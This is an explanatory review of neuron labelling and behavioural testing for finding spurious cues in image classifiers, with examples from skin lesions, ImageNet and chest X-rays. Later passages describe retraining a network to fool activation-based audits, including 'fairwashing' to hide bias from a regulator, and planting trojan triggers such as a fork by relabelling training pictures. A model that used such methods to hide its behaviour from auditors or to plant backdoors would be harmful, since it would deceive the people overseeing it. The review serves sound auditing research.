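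Some entries on the spurious list are very similar to entries on the valid list. For example, "white spots" is listed as spurious but "white dots" as a valid sign of disease, and "vascular skin" is listed as spurious but "vascular blush" as valid. The audit depends on a model trained on skin images to tell these apart. The model may be able to, but someone without medical training could not check the result by eye.

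The search found neurons for a measurement scale bar (403), blue plasters (508) and red skin (272). Relevance scores showed that the network used all three. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while the scale bar counted slightly more towards melanoma. Plasters are the more worrying cue, because a plaster beside a melanoma could make the network more likely to miss the cancer.

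All three were on the list before the audit began, and the list came from earlier reports of artefacts in skin images. Like the printed-names experiment, this audit therefore tested only whether labels can locate a known cue. Dreyer and colleagues had also trained this network with a penalty on neuron activations, which made neurons easier to interpret in their other experiments. A hospital's existing classifier may be harder to search if it was trained without that penalty.

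### Pruning against retraining

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned (set to zero) the 40 neurons with artefact labels, out of 512 in the last layer before the output, without retraining the network. In the second, they used the same neurons to find and remove training pictures with artefacts, then retrained the network while pasting handmade artefacts onto random pictures. The pasted artefacts are no longer correlated with either diagnosis, so using them does not improve the network's predictions.

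Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, and accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The test set has 2,533 images, so the melanoma gain is at most 35 images.

A clean test set can't show whether a network still reacts to plasters. Worst-group accuracy can't show this either, because the test set contains no melanomas with a plaster or red skin, the group that matters most for safety. Dreyer and colleagues had no image generator for skin lesions, so they cut rulers and plasters out of real test pictures and pasted them into clean ones. To simulate red skin, they mixed 30% of a fixed pink into every pixel.

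Pruning barely helped on these altered pictures. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma pictures still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to all three artefacts.

As in the printed-names experiment, the deleted neurons were evidently not the only ones that carried the cue. The other 472 neurons in that layer could carry part of it without matching any phrase on the spurious list.

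The tint result is also hard to interpret. According to the relevance scores, red skin counted towards "other", so a red tint should have pushed the network towards the right answer on non-melanoma pictures, but accuracy on them fell. This is probably because the tint covers the mole as well as the skin around it, and so changes colours that the network legitimately uses. If so, the test overstates how much the network relied on red skin, and part of the accuracy drop that pruning failed to fix was not caused by a spurious cue.

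The retraining result has a different weakness. The network was trained and tested on pasted artefacts, though the test artefacts came from real pictures. Neuron labels saved work by helping to find the contaminated training pictures, but an engineer who already suspects plasters can paste them onto training pictures without labelling any neurons.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

SemanticLens averages everything in the images that activate a neuron most strongly, so the neuron's label includes any cue that always appears with the real trigger. Bouanani and colleagues try to remove such cues by comparing each image with a closely related one.

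For each strongly activating picture x⁺, their method looks for the most similar picture x⁻ among those that activate the neuron less than its average. If φ(x) is the vector of a picture, scaled to length 1, the method then subtracts what the two have in common:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. The neuron's position is the activation-weighted sum of the vectors v over all its pairs, and its label is the phrase that best fits this position.

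In an invented example, a neuron responds to plasters, but its strongest pictures all show a plaster beside a mole. φ(x⁺) is 0.6 × "plaster" + 0.8 × "mole", with the two directions at right angles. Without subtraction, the neuron is labelled "mole" and the auditor sees nothing suspicious. The partner picture shows a mole without a plaster, so φ(x⁻) is "mole". Subtracting half of the mole component (γ = 0.5) leaves 0.6 × "plaster" + 0.4 × "mole", and subtracting all of it (γ = 1) leaves only "plaster". Both values of γ give the neuron the correct label, "plaster".

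Bouanani and colleagues also use the pairs to write better candidate labels. They show a vision-language model a grid of nine strongly activating pictures and a grid of their nine partners, and ask it for three concepts that appear in every picture in the first grid and are absent from the second.

On ordinary photographs, the method corrected a label from "spider" to "spider web", and images generated from its labels activated the neurons about 14% more strongly than images generated from SemanticLens labels. It can also subtract too much. The partners for an elephant neuron were other animals from the same habitat, so the method subtracted "animal" and the label became "elephant tree", a plant.

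#### Results on skin lesions

For the medical test, Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 sparse autoencoder features of WhyLesion-CLIP, using 16 pairs of pictures for each. Their basic list of labels held only the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019, and they then extended it with labels written by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Because no image generator was available, they used DermLIP, a separate image-text model for dermatology, to rate how well each label fit each picture. A label's score is the correlation between those ratings and the feature's activations.

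| Labelling method | Eight diagnoses only | Plus labels written from strong pictures | Plus labels written from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| Contrastive projection, γ = 1 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| Contrastive projection, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

Candidates written from pairs improved every method's score, by an average of 35% over the basic list. Most of that gain came from methods that started low, and CLIP-Dissect gained only 6%. The contrastive projection has the highest score in the table, 0.025 above CLIP-Dissect, but each score has a standard error of about 0.022, so 64 neurons are too few to be confident in that lead.

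The best value of γ depends on the type of image, so an auditor who moves to another kind of scan would have to find it again. Full subtraction was best or nearly best on photographs, but the best value on skin images was 0.5. Magnified skin images look so alike that a neuron's strongly activating images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96, and full subtraction removed most of the useful information. WhyLesion-CLIP supplied both the neurons and the vectors used to choose their labels, so a confusion inside that model could pass into the labels unnoticed.

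Two neurons show what the pairs add. For one, every method chose "hair shafts present" when the candidates came from strong pictures alone, but the projection and SemanticLens chose "dense scalp hairs" when the candidates came from pairs. For the other, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which names a way of magnifying hair and scalp. An auditor would probably have flagged that neuron as responding to the camera technique. But the partner pictures came from the same technique, and the projection labelled the neuron "longitudinal nail streaks", a feature of the body, which would have prevented the false alarm. Bouanani and colleagues didn't edit the model or measure any change in diagnosis, so they showed an improvement only in the labels.

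### Corrections that start from named concepts

*S²COPE* (2026) gives the clearest figures for a correction, though it names concepts in images instead of labelling neurons. It addresses coloured calibration patches, which are associated with harmless moles in the ISIC collection. A trained generator proposed concepts for 29,967 ISIC images without being given the names of artefacts or told which images had patches. Its concepts included "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture".

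The researchers used these concepts to filter out pictures with patches and then retrained a probe, a small classifier on top of a frozen vision-language model. To test it, they inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the probe had classified correctly. The patch made the probe misclassify 74.9% of these pictures before the correction and still 59.9% afterwards.

The filter found 83.4% of the pictures with artefacts, and 95.5% of the pictures it flagged had one. For every 1,000 pictures with artefacts, it would remove 834, along with about 39 clean ones, and leave 166 in the training data. The missed pictures may explain part of the remaining error. The discovery was only partly automatic, because although the names appeared without prompting, the researchers used group labels for the patches to decide which groups of concepts to filter.

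Reviewers who know the field can judge features themselves instead of relying on automated labels. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to microscope slides of tissue. People picked out the features that responded to artefacts, and the researchers retrained the tumour classifier without them. A pathologist judged that 75% of the features found on one dataset and 86% on another captured a single pathological pattern.

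*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looks for outliers among heatmaps, much as SpRAy does, and among neurons, much as DORA does. Both searches found pacemakers, though a person still has to recognise them in the images.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses language-model agents to judge whether features are spurious. Each agent sees a row of chest X-rays with the feature's active patches highlighted and scores the feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). The instructions include broad categories, such as medical devices, image borders, printed text and positioning, which could help the agents catch a cue that nobody had thought to list. However, one prompt also includes the fact that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a chest drain.

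## How wrong or incomplete labels mislead an audit

Audits that use neuron labels can go wrong before anyone edits the network. The labelling method picks a few pictures for each neuron and describes them in a few words, and the auditor often sees only the words. The auditor wastes time on a harmless neuron with a suspicious label or deletes something useful, while a spurious neuron with a harmless label stays in the network because nobody tests it.

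### Misleading exemplar sets

In the invented cow classifier, 950 of 1,000 cows stand on grass. Suppose one neuron responds to muzzles and ignores the ground. If its 15 exemplars are drawn at random from the cow pictures, there is a 46% chance (0.95^15) that all of them show grass. A method that looks for what the pictures share may well label the neuron "grass", and the auditor then deletes a neuron that helps to recognise cows. A real grass neuron could just as easily get the label "cows", as the plaster neuron in the medical example got "mole".

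Highlighting or cropping the active region reduces this problem. So does the contrastive method from the medical studies, which subtracts whatever a similar but less active picture also contains. But cropping may make labels less precise. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Bai and colleagues, which captions crops, and found that its labels were often too broad, such as "various perched creatures". They think this is because crops are hard to interpret without their surroundings. Their evidence is indirect, but FALCON, another method that depends on crops, also did badly on the same benchmark.

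An exemplar set is also a tiny sample. MAIA's 15 pictures come from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so they are 0.03% of the collection and show only the neuron's strongest responses. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that someone can change these pictures and leave the network's predictions almost alone. They retrained AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, to minimise

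α × (attack loss) + (1 − α) × (maintain loss).

The maintain loss grows as the network's outputs move away from those of the original network. In the simplest attack, the attack loss is the sum of each channel's squared activations on its ten top pictures, so training pushes those activations towards zero. Attacking every channel of the fifth convolutional layer at once replaced the original top pictures with others and lowered accuracy by less than half a point, to 56.2%.

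A second attack lifts 100 decoy pictures of one chosen class to the top of every channel in a layer. The third, which Nanfack and colleagues call fairwashing, could be used by a company that has to show a biased model to a regulator. The company has photographs of people labeled by gender, race or age, and the regulator doesn't. It retrains the network until each suspicious neuron has the same average activation and average squared activation on both groups of people. The aim is to make the neuron's top pictures look balanced while the model's decisions stay as biased as before. Nanfack and colleagues report that all three attacks worked to some degree. Wang and colleagues found possible racial bias in a CelebA classifier by looking at the top pictures of face neurons, the kind of inspection that fairwashing is meant to defeat.

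Most auditors examine networks that nobody has tampered with, so the attack matters to them mainly as evidence that two networks can make nearly the same predictions and have very different exemplar sets. The difference would be less serious if the retraining only moved a feature from one neuron to another, because an auditor who labels the whole layer would still find it. Nanfack and colleagues call this shift the whack-a-mole problem and check for it by comparing each attacked channel with the other channels of the original network.

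### Labels that name the wrong thing

A labelling method can also describe a good exemplar set badly. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes three examples of MILAN's mistakes, each of which would affect an audit differently.

| What a person saw in the exemplars | MILAN's label | Likely effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects | "Noodle dishes" | A search for "instrument" doesn't find the neuron |
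| Sea life | "Similar color patterns" | The label is too vague to look suspicious for any class |
| The crowd | "Athletes" | For the class "ballplayer", a spurious feature looks like a core one |

In the first mistake, MILAN mislabeled brass instruments in a neuron's exemplars as noodles. The third, in which MILAN described the context, is the most dangerous for an auditor because the label is plausible.

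It is hard to say how often labels are wrong, because nobody knows for certain what a real neuron responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore built 85 artificial neurons whose correct labels are known. Each is an object detector that detects whatever its text description names and returns its confidence as the activation. Some respond to one thing ("stripes"), some to either of two things ("dog" or "instrument"), and some to one thing only when another is present ("dog" with "leash"). Crowdworkers saw each neuron's true description and chose which of two labels matched it better. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials, a human expert's to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to a human expert's in 53%, which is close to chance.

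These percentages rank the methods but don't give the share of correct labels, because a judge who sees two bad labels still has to choose one. The artificial neurons are also simpler than real ones, because the detector can't reproduce a neuron that responds to edges or to the radial pattern that petals and bicycle wheels share.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether the labels of real neurons predict their activations. GPT-4 wrote prompts for pictures that should excite a neuron according to its label and for unrelated pictures, and an image generator produced the pictures. The table gives the average activation on the matching pictures minus the average on the unrelated ones for ResNet-152, a large ImageNet network. Activation scales differ between layers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

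| Part of the network | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |

In blocks 1 and 2, the labels predicted almost nothing, and the experts' labels did no better. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so each row of their results covers just two to eight neurons. MAIA clearly outperformed MILAN only in the last block. These results are a reason to be cautious about labels for neurons in the middle of a network, including some of the 300 text labels in the printed-names experiment, though that network was smaller.

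If MAIA generates a picture that activates the neuron more than any exemplar did, it sometimes stops experimenting and describes only that picture. In one case, an underwater scene gave a very high activation, and MAIA returned a far too specific label without testing anything else.

#### Two methods, one set of neurons

Another way to judge labels is to check whether two methods agree. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared labels from their method, LINE, with those from DEXTER, a 2025 method that searches for a text prompt whose generated pictures activate the neuron. Both methods labelled neurons from Salient ImageNet, the crowd workers' survey. LINE prompts a language model for a candidate label, has an image generator make five pictures of it, and records the neuron's average activation on them as a score. The language model receives the list of past scores before its next guess. After ten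 rounds and one attempt at a summary, LINE keeps the highest-scoring label.

| Class | Neuron | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | 1100 | truck | European fire salamander |
| Rifle | 400 | rifle | grand piano |
| Daisy | 120 | daisy | ground beetle |
| Seat belt | 116 | field | car mirror |
| Seat belt | 1493 | railway | car mirror |
| Seat belt | 50 | park | car mirror |
| Bathing cap | 755 | population | graduation attire |

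Some labels differ less than this. For jeeps, rifles and daisies, whose top neurons mostly respond to core features, the two methods named roughly the same kind of thing for 8 of 15 neurons, if a tractor and a golf cart count as the same kind. Zaigrajew and colleagues call this strong alignment, which overstates the agreement. For the 15 neurons from patio, bathing cap and seat belt, classes with many spurious features, the methods never gave the same label, although some pairs were related, such as "porch" and "sliding door".

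An auditor who reads DEXTER's labels for the seat-belt neurons would suspect the scenery outside the car and collect pictures of seat belts with different views, while one who reads LINE's labels would suspect the mirror. Both labels could be partly right, because a neuron that fires on salamanders may also fire on jeeps, and LINE picks whatever excites the neuron most, whether or not it ever appears with the class.

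Zaigrajew and colleagues say that LINE did not discover what the "graduation attire" neuron responds to, and they suggest that the starting list of ImageNet class names contained nothing close to it. The generated pictures activated the neuron only weakly, which gave the label a low score. An auditor who received the label without the score would have no warning that it was wrong.

### One label for several meanings

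MILAN's label for a neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes leaves out the cupcakes, so an auditor of a dog classifier who read it would probably not investigate the neuron further.

An agent or a search can also miss a neuron's second meaning. Zaigrajew and colleagues published LINE's full search for one neuron's label in a scene classifier. The starting list included "pool table", which scored 0.88, ahead of "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. In the remaining rounds it proposed labels like "iron", "heavy bar" and "weight bar", and twice repeated labels already on the list. The final label was "weightlifting", which leaves out pool tables.

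That label looks harmless for a class like "gymnasium", but an auditor would not learn from it that a pool table might push an image towards the same class. LINE keeps its list of scores, with "pool table" in second place, so an auditor who reads past the top label could find the second meaning.

### Why common scores don't catch bad labels

Auditors could ignore bad labels if each label came with a reliable score for how well it describes its neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 such scoring methods and found that most fail simple tests.

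| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall here is the share of the neuron's active pictures that contain the named thing. Precision is the share of pictures containing the named thing on which the neuron is active. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that contain the named thing and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" is too general but can score as well as "pet" on recall, while "dog" is too narrow but can score as well on precision. An auditor who looks at a neuron's top pictures and checks that the label fits them is measuring recall, so labels that are too general will pass.

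Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for the scores used to evaluate neuron labels. The first removes a correct label from a random half of the pictures it applies to, imitating a label that is too specific. The second adds the label to pictures where it doesn't belong, imitating one that is too general. A usable score should fall in both cases. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall on top pictures failed, as did AUC and MAD, the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the named thing. The researchers classified the crowd ratings of CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's own method, as close to recall, and MAIA's test on generated pictures as close to MAD. Passing is a minimum requirement, so these five scores may have other faults.

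AUC can be nearly perfect for a label that misses half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 pictures, 50 of dog faces and 50 of cupcakes, and its label is "dog faces". The set contains no other dog faces. The AUC is the chance that a picture with the label activates the neuron more than a picture without it. A dog face always activates the neuron more than any of the 9,900 inactive pictures, and more than a cupcake half the time. The AUC is therefore (9,900 + 25) / 9,950, or 0.997, while the IoU is 0.5.

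Zaigrajew and colleagues knew of this problem and scored their labels both ways. To compute the correlation, they had a separate image-text model rate how well every picture in the collection fits the label, then compared those ratings with the neuron's activations.

| Networks tested | Score | LINE | Bai and colleagues | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | AUC | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
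| All six | Correlation | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-50 trained on scenes | AUC | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50 trained on scenes | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.024 |

LINE leads by a wide margin on AUC but only a small one on correlation, and for the scene network the method of Bai and colleagues has the higher correlation. A bug in that method's code lowered its results on two of the six networks. An auditor who compared tools by AUC alone could choose the wrong one. LINE's search also seems to improve the AUC more than it improves the labels. Ten rounds of refinement raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047.

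All the correlations are very low, partly because the image-text model's scores are crude and most pictures in the collection are unrelated to any given label. Missing meanings also seem to lower them, since joining LINE's three best labels into one description raised the correlation from 0.047 to 0.072. Zaigrajew and colleagues still kept the single label as their main result, because the joined ones can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

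### From label errors to a list of suspects

Even good labels produce many false alarms when few neurons are spurious. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and 20 of them respond to spurious features. Suppose also that the labels expose 80% of the spurious neurons and make 5% of the others look suspicious. (All these numbers are invented. Neither the MILAN edit nor the MAIA edit measured such rates.)

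| | Spurious | Not spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | about 25 | about 41 |
| Not flagged | 4 | about 467 | about 471 |
| Total | 20 | 492 | 512 |

Only 39% of the flagged neurons are spurious, and this share falls when the layer has fewer spurious neurons. If it had 5 instead of 20, the labels would flag 4 of them along with about 25 others, so only about one in seven flagged neurons would be spurious.

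Deleting all 41 flagged neurons would remove 8% of the layer, including about 25 neurons flagged by mistake. Removing random neurons did little damage in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but the mistakenly flagged neurons would not be a random selection. These neurons have labels that mention things like grass, water or text, which are core features for some classes, so deleting them would probably lower accuracy on those classes while barely changing the average.

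The four spurious neurons that nobody flagged are a separate risk. They keep their influence if the auditor only sets the flagged neurons to zero, but if the auditor also refits the last layer on the original training images, as in the MAIA edit, the new layer can give them more weight.

### Testing the labels

A label is only a hypothesis, and an auditor should test it before editing anything. The MILAN paper likewise calls its descriptions partial and potentially noisy, and presents them as a supplement to expert review. Testing reduces false alarms. Suppose a test confirms 90% of the spurious neurons on the list and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. It would leave about 14 spurious neurons and 2 or 3 harmless ones, so about 85% of the remaining neurons would be spurious.

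The usual tests, ablation and picture edits, catch different errors.

| Error | Ablating the neuron | Editing the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars share a background that the neuron ignores | Doesn't catch it: measures reliance, whatever the neuron responds to | Catches it if someone changes the background |
| Label names the wrong thing | Doesn't catch it, for the same reason | Catches it: the activation stays high without the named thing |
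| Label gives one meaning out of several | May catch it, if accuracy changes in an unexpected class | Usually misses it: removing the named thing still lowers the activation |
| Label is right, but the classifier doesn't use the neuron | Catches it, if related neurons are ablated together as well | Misses it: the neuron responds as the label predicts |
| Spurious neuron has a harmless label | Nobody runs the test | Nobody runs the test |

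Testing labels by editing pictures can also go wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the object named in the label from photographs of scenes. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching neuron's activation close to zero, which supports those labels. In other cases the model left the object in the picture or changed something unrelated, so a person had to inspect the results. Some edited pictures had a different resolution from the originals, which could lower the activation by itself.

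That last fault would make wrong labels look right, since any edit might lower the activation. An auditor can check for it by having the same model remove something the label doesn't mention, such as a tree beside the volcano. If the activation falls as much as before, the test on that picture gives no evidence for the label. Failed edits have also led MAIA to the wrong label.

Neither test helps with the last row of the table, because the auditor uses the labels to choose which neurons to test. In the invented layer, testing all 41 suspect neurons perfectly would still leave four spurious neurons in place. The auditor could ignore the labels and ablate all 512 neurons one at a time, which takes only 512 runs of the test set. But those runs would expose the grass neuron only if the test set included pictures of cows away from grass, which an auditor would collect only if they already suspected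 grass.

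## Labels and behavioural tests compared at finding hidden cues

A behavioural test uses only a classifier's input images and outputs, so it works on any kind of network, including commercial services whose weights are secret. It also measures reliance directly. If a classifier stops recognising a cow when the meadow is removed from the image, it relied on the meadow, whichever neurons were involved. The difficulty is knowing which feature to remove.

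### Tests on pictures the auditor chooses

Measuring accuracy by subgroup requires group labels and enough images in every group. A classifier that recognises 40% of cows photographed on beaches will get at least four of five such images right about 9% of the time, so a tester with five images will sometimes pass it.

When rare photographs are in short supply, a tester can swap backgrounds instead, for example by cutting a cow out of a meadow, pasting it onto a beach, and comparing the classifier's answers on the two images. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset from cut-out birds in much the same way. The method requires an outline of each animal, and the pasted edges can affect the classifier's answers. It also misses cues that are cut out with the animal, such as an ear tag, because they appear in both images.

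With an image generator, the tester can write prompts such as "a cow on a beach" instead of collecting photographs. The generator has to produce good images of the subject, which ruled this out for Dreyer and colleagues' skin lesions, and the tester still has to guess that beaches might matter. Olivia Wiles and colleagues automated part of this by captioning generated images that a classifier gets wrong. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) write in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* that the user of that method must first name the true class and the wrong answer to look for. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000 such pairs.

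Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use a test that needs no suspected cue. Their vision transformers work on 196 patches per picture, and the vector for each patch is its token. They remove one token at a time from a correctly classified picture and record how far the confidence in the right class falls:

Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_(−k),

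where ŷ is the confidence on the whole picture and ŷ_(−k) the confidence without token k. They then compare the tokens outside a box around the object with those inside it. One ratio divides the average Δ outside by the average inside, and another does the same with the largest values. A ratio above 1 suggests that the classifier relied more on the surroundings than on the object.

The two ratios can disagree. In a hypothetical image, a cow fills a box of 60 patches, and removing one of them lowers the confidence by 0.01 on average and 0.05 at most. A watermark sits in one of the 136 patches outside the box. Removing it lowers the confidence by 0.20, and removing any other outside patch changes nothing. The ratio of the largest values, outside to inside, is 4, which reveals the watermark. The ratio of the averages is only about 0.15, because the 135 irrelevant patches dilute the watermark's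 effect.

Grass is harder to catch this way than a watermark. If grass covers all 136 outside patches, removing one leaves the other 135, so the classifier's confidence may hardly change even if it depends heavily on grass. On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found classes with many pictures in which several models relied strongly on something other than the object. Watermarks were among the common sources. Nobody had to name watermarks beforehand, but someone had to draw the boxes and look at the pictures selected using the ratios.

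### Keywords from the classifier's mistakes

The remaining behavioural tests start from pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Domino and Failure Direction, two methods from 2022, use CLIP's vectors for the pictures. Domino groups a class's pictures into clusters and looks for clusters with many errors, while Failure Direction fits a boundary between the pictures the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues object that both methods then describe the result with words from a fixed list, so they can't name a cue that isn't on the list.

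Their own method, Bias-to-Text, takes its words from captions. It goes through one class at a time:

1. Collect the validation pictures of the class that the classifier got wrong.
2. Write a caption for each with a captioning model.
3. Extract up to 20 common keywords from the captions.
4. Score each keyword a by s(a) = sim(a, wrong pictures) − sim(a, correct pictures), where sim is the average similarity that CLIP finds between the word and the pictures.

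The last step removes words that describe the whole class. Captions of misclassified waterbirds contained both "bird" and "bamboo forest". "Bird" scored −0.09 because it fits the correctly classified pictures just as well, while "bamboo forest" scored 3.61. "Forest" and "woods" scored about 2.3 and 2.2. For blond people in CelebA, the keyword was "man", which scored 1.06. Captioning the 19,867 CelebA validation pictures took about half an hour on one graphics card, and the other steps took less than a minute.

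In the invented cow test set, the classifier gets about 59 of the 1,000 cows wrong, and 30 of those are on a beach. "Beach" would fit about half of the wrong pictures and 2% of the correct ones, so the keyword extractor should score it highly. With five beach cows instead of 50, only three of about 33 errors would show a beach, and the extractor could miss it.

Kim and colleagues also found cues that benchmark designers had not planted. On ImageNet, a CLIP classifier mistook ants for bees, and the keyword for those errors was "flower". On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different income levels, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave", apparently because wardrobes in poorer homes are often in dark rooms.

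Like a neuron label, a keyword is only a hypothesis about what the classifier relies on. Ants on flowers may be confused with bees because of the flower, or because photographers take both in close-up, and removing the flower from the pictures would test this. Some keywords have nothing to do with spurious features. "Bee" came up for ImageNet's class "fly" because some of the pictures were bees filed under the wrong class, and "baby" came up for stethoscopes that the classifier mistook for babies' dummies, which look similar.

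| Test | What the auditor needs | Cues likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by subgroup | Group labels and pictures in every group | Any feature that nobody labelled |
| Background swap | An outline of each object | Cues attached to the object |
| Generated pictures | A generator that can draw the subject well | Anything the prompts don't vary |
| Token removal | A vision transformer and a box around each object | Cues inside the box or spread over many patches |
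| Error clusters and keywords | Class labels, enough errors, a model that can describe the subject | Cues that accompany the class in every available picture |

### Cues that cause no errors

Neuron labels ought to help most with the case in the last row of the table. If every cow in the test set stands on grass, relying on grass causes no errors on cows, so there are no such errors to caption or cluster. A tester could still swap the background or generate a beach, but would first have to think of the ground as a possible cue. A neuron that responds to grass does so whether or not the test set contains an exception. If its exemplars come from a broad collection that includes lawns and football pitches as well as cows, the label may well be "grass", and the auditor then knows which background to swap.

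Both approaches fail when the hidden cue is absent from the auditor's pictures. For example, an attacker might train the classifier to output "cow" whenever a certain sticker appears. If no picture in the auditor's collection has the sticker, the classifier makes no errors there that reveal the cue, and no exemplar set drawn from the collection can show the sticker. The auditor would need a method that generates new pictures.

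These arguments only cover what each method could find, so an experimenter has to hide a cue without telling participants to measure what people find in practice.

### Explanations shown to people who don't know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital's text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class.

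A behavioural test checked whether a network relied on the cue. It added the cue to pictures that the network did not assign to the cue's class and measured the share that switched to that class. Networks with a share above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those below 0.1 counted as normal. The test works well, but only for someone who has the cue and can paste it into pictures.

The researchers studied heatmaps, TCAV and influence functions, none of which uses neuron labels. Heatmaps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. TCAV is the most similar to searching neuron labels for chosen words, since both need the concept in advance. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but when they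 compared only the scores of the ordinary clinical concepts, they could not tell a network that relied on a cue from one that didn't.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other. Participants judged a dog-breed classifier using either one kind of explanation or its predictions alone, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. The table gives the median ratings.

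| Shown to participants | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were told about the cues and had TCAV rejected the spurious network. Among people who weren't told, the median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with all three explanations. That was one point lower than with predictions alone, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But people shown influential pictures also gave the normal network a median of 3, so a 3 doesn't show that people had found the cue.

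Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind on pictures of simple shapes, and they tested the second classifier on networks left out of its training. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With the cues "square", "stripe" and "noise", the second classifier's accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 from heatmaps and 0.80 to 0.89 from influential training pictures.

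The judge did well even on pictures from the affected class that lacked the cue, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 from heatmaps. So a network's dependence on a cue can be detected from explanations of pictures without it. An auditor can't easily do this, though, because the judge learned what to look for from 140 networks that Cardozo and colleagues had already sorted into spurious and normal, and an auditor has one network and no such collection. The pictures also showed toy shapes, which are far simpler than photographs.

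Neuron labels turn internal information into words, which might let people notice what they miss in a heatmap. Neither study tested that.

### Recovering planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jaguar's coat. The other four were ordinary objects that already appear in photographs, such as a fork, which was supposed to make the network answer "cicada".

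The fork trojan is the closest to a natural spurious feature. The researchers planted it only by changing the class labels of some training pictures that contained forks, about one in 1,500 of all pictures. It worked on 31% of the validation pictures with a fork, while the patches worked on more than 90%. An auditor who grouped the network's errors by predicted class might well find forks in the pictures misclassified as cicadas. Taking keywords from errors grouped by true class, as in Bias-to-Text, would do worse, since forks appear in pictures of many classes. Error keywords would miss the smiley face because it appears in almost no ordinary photographs.

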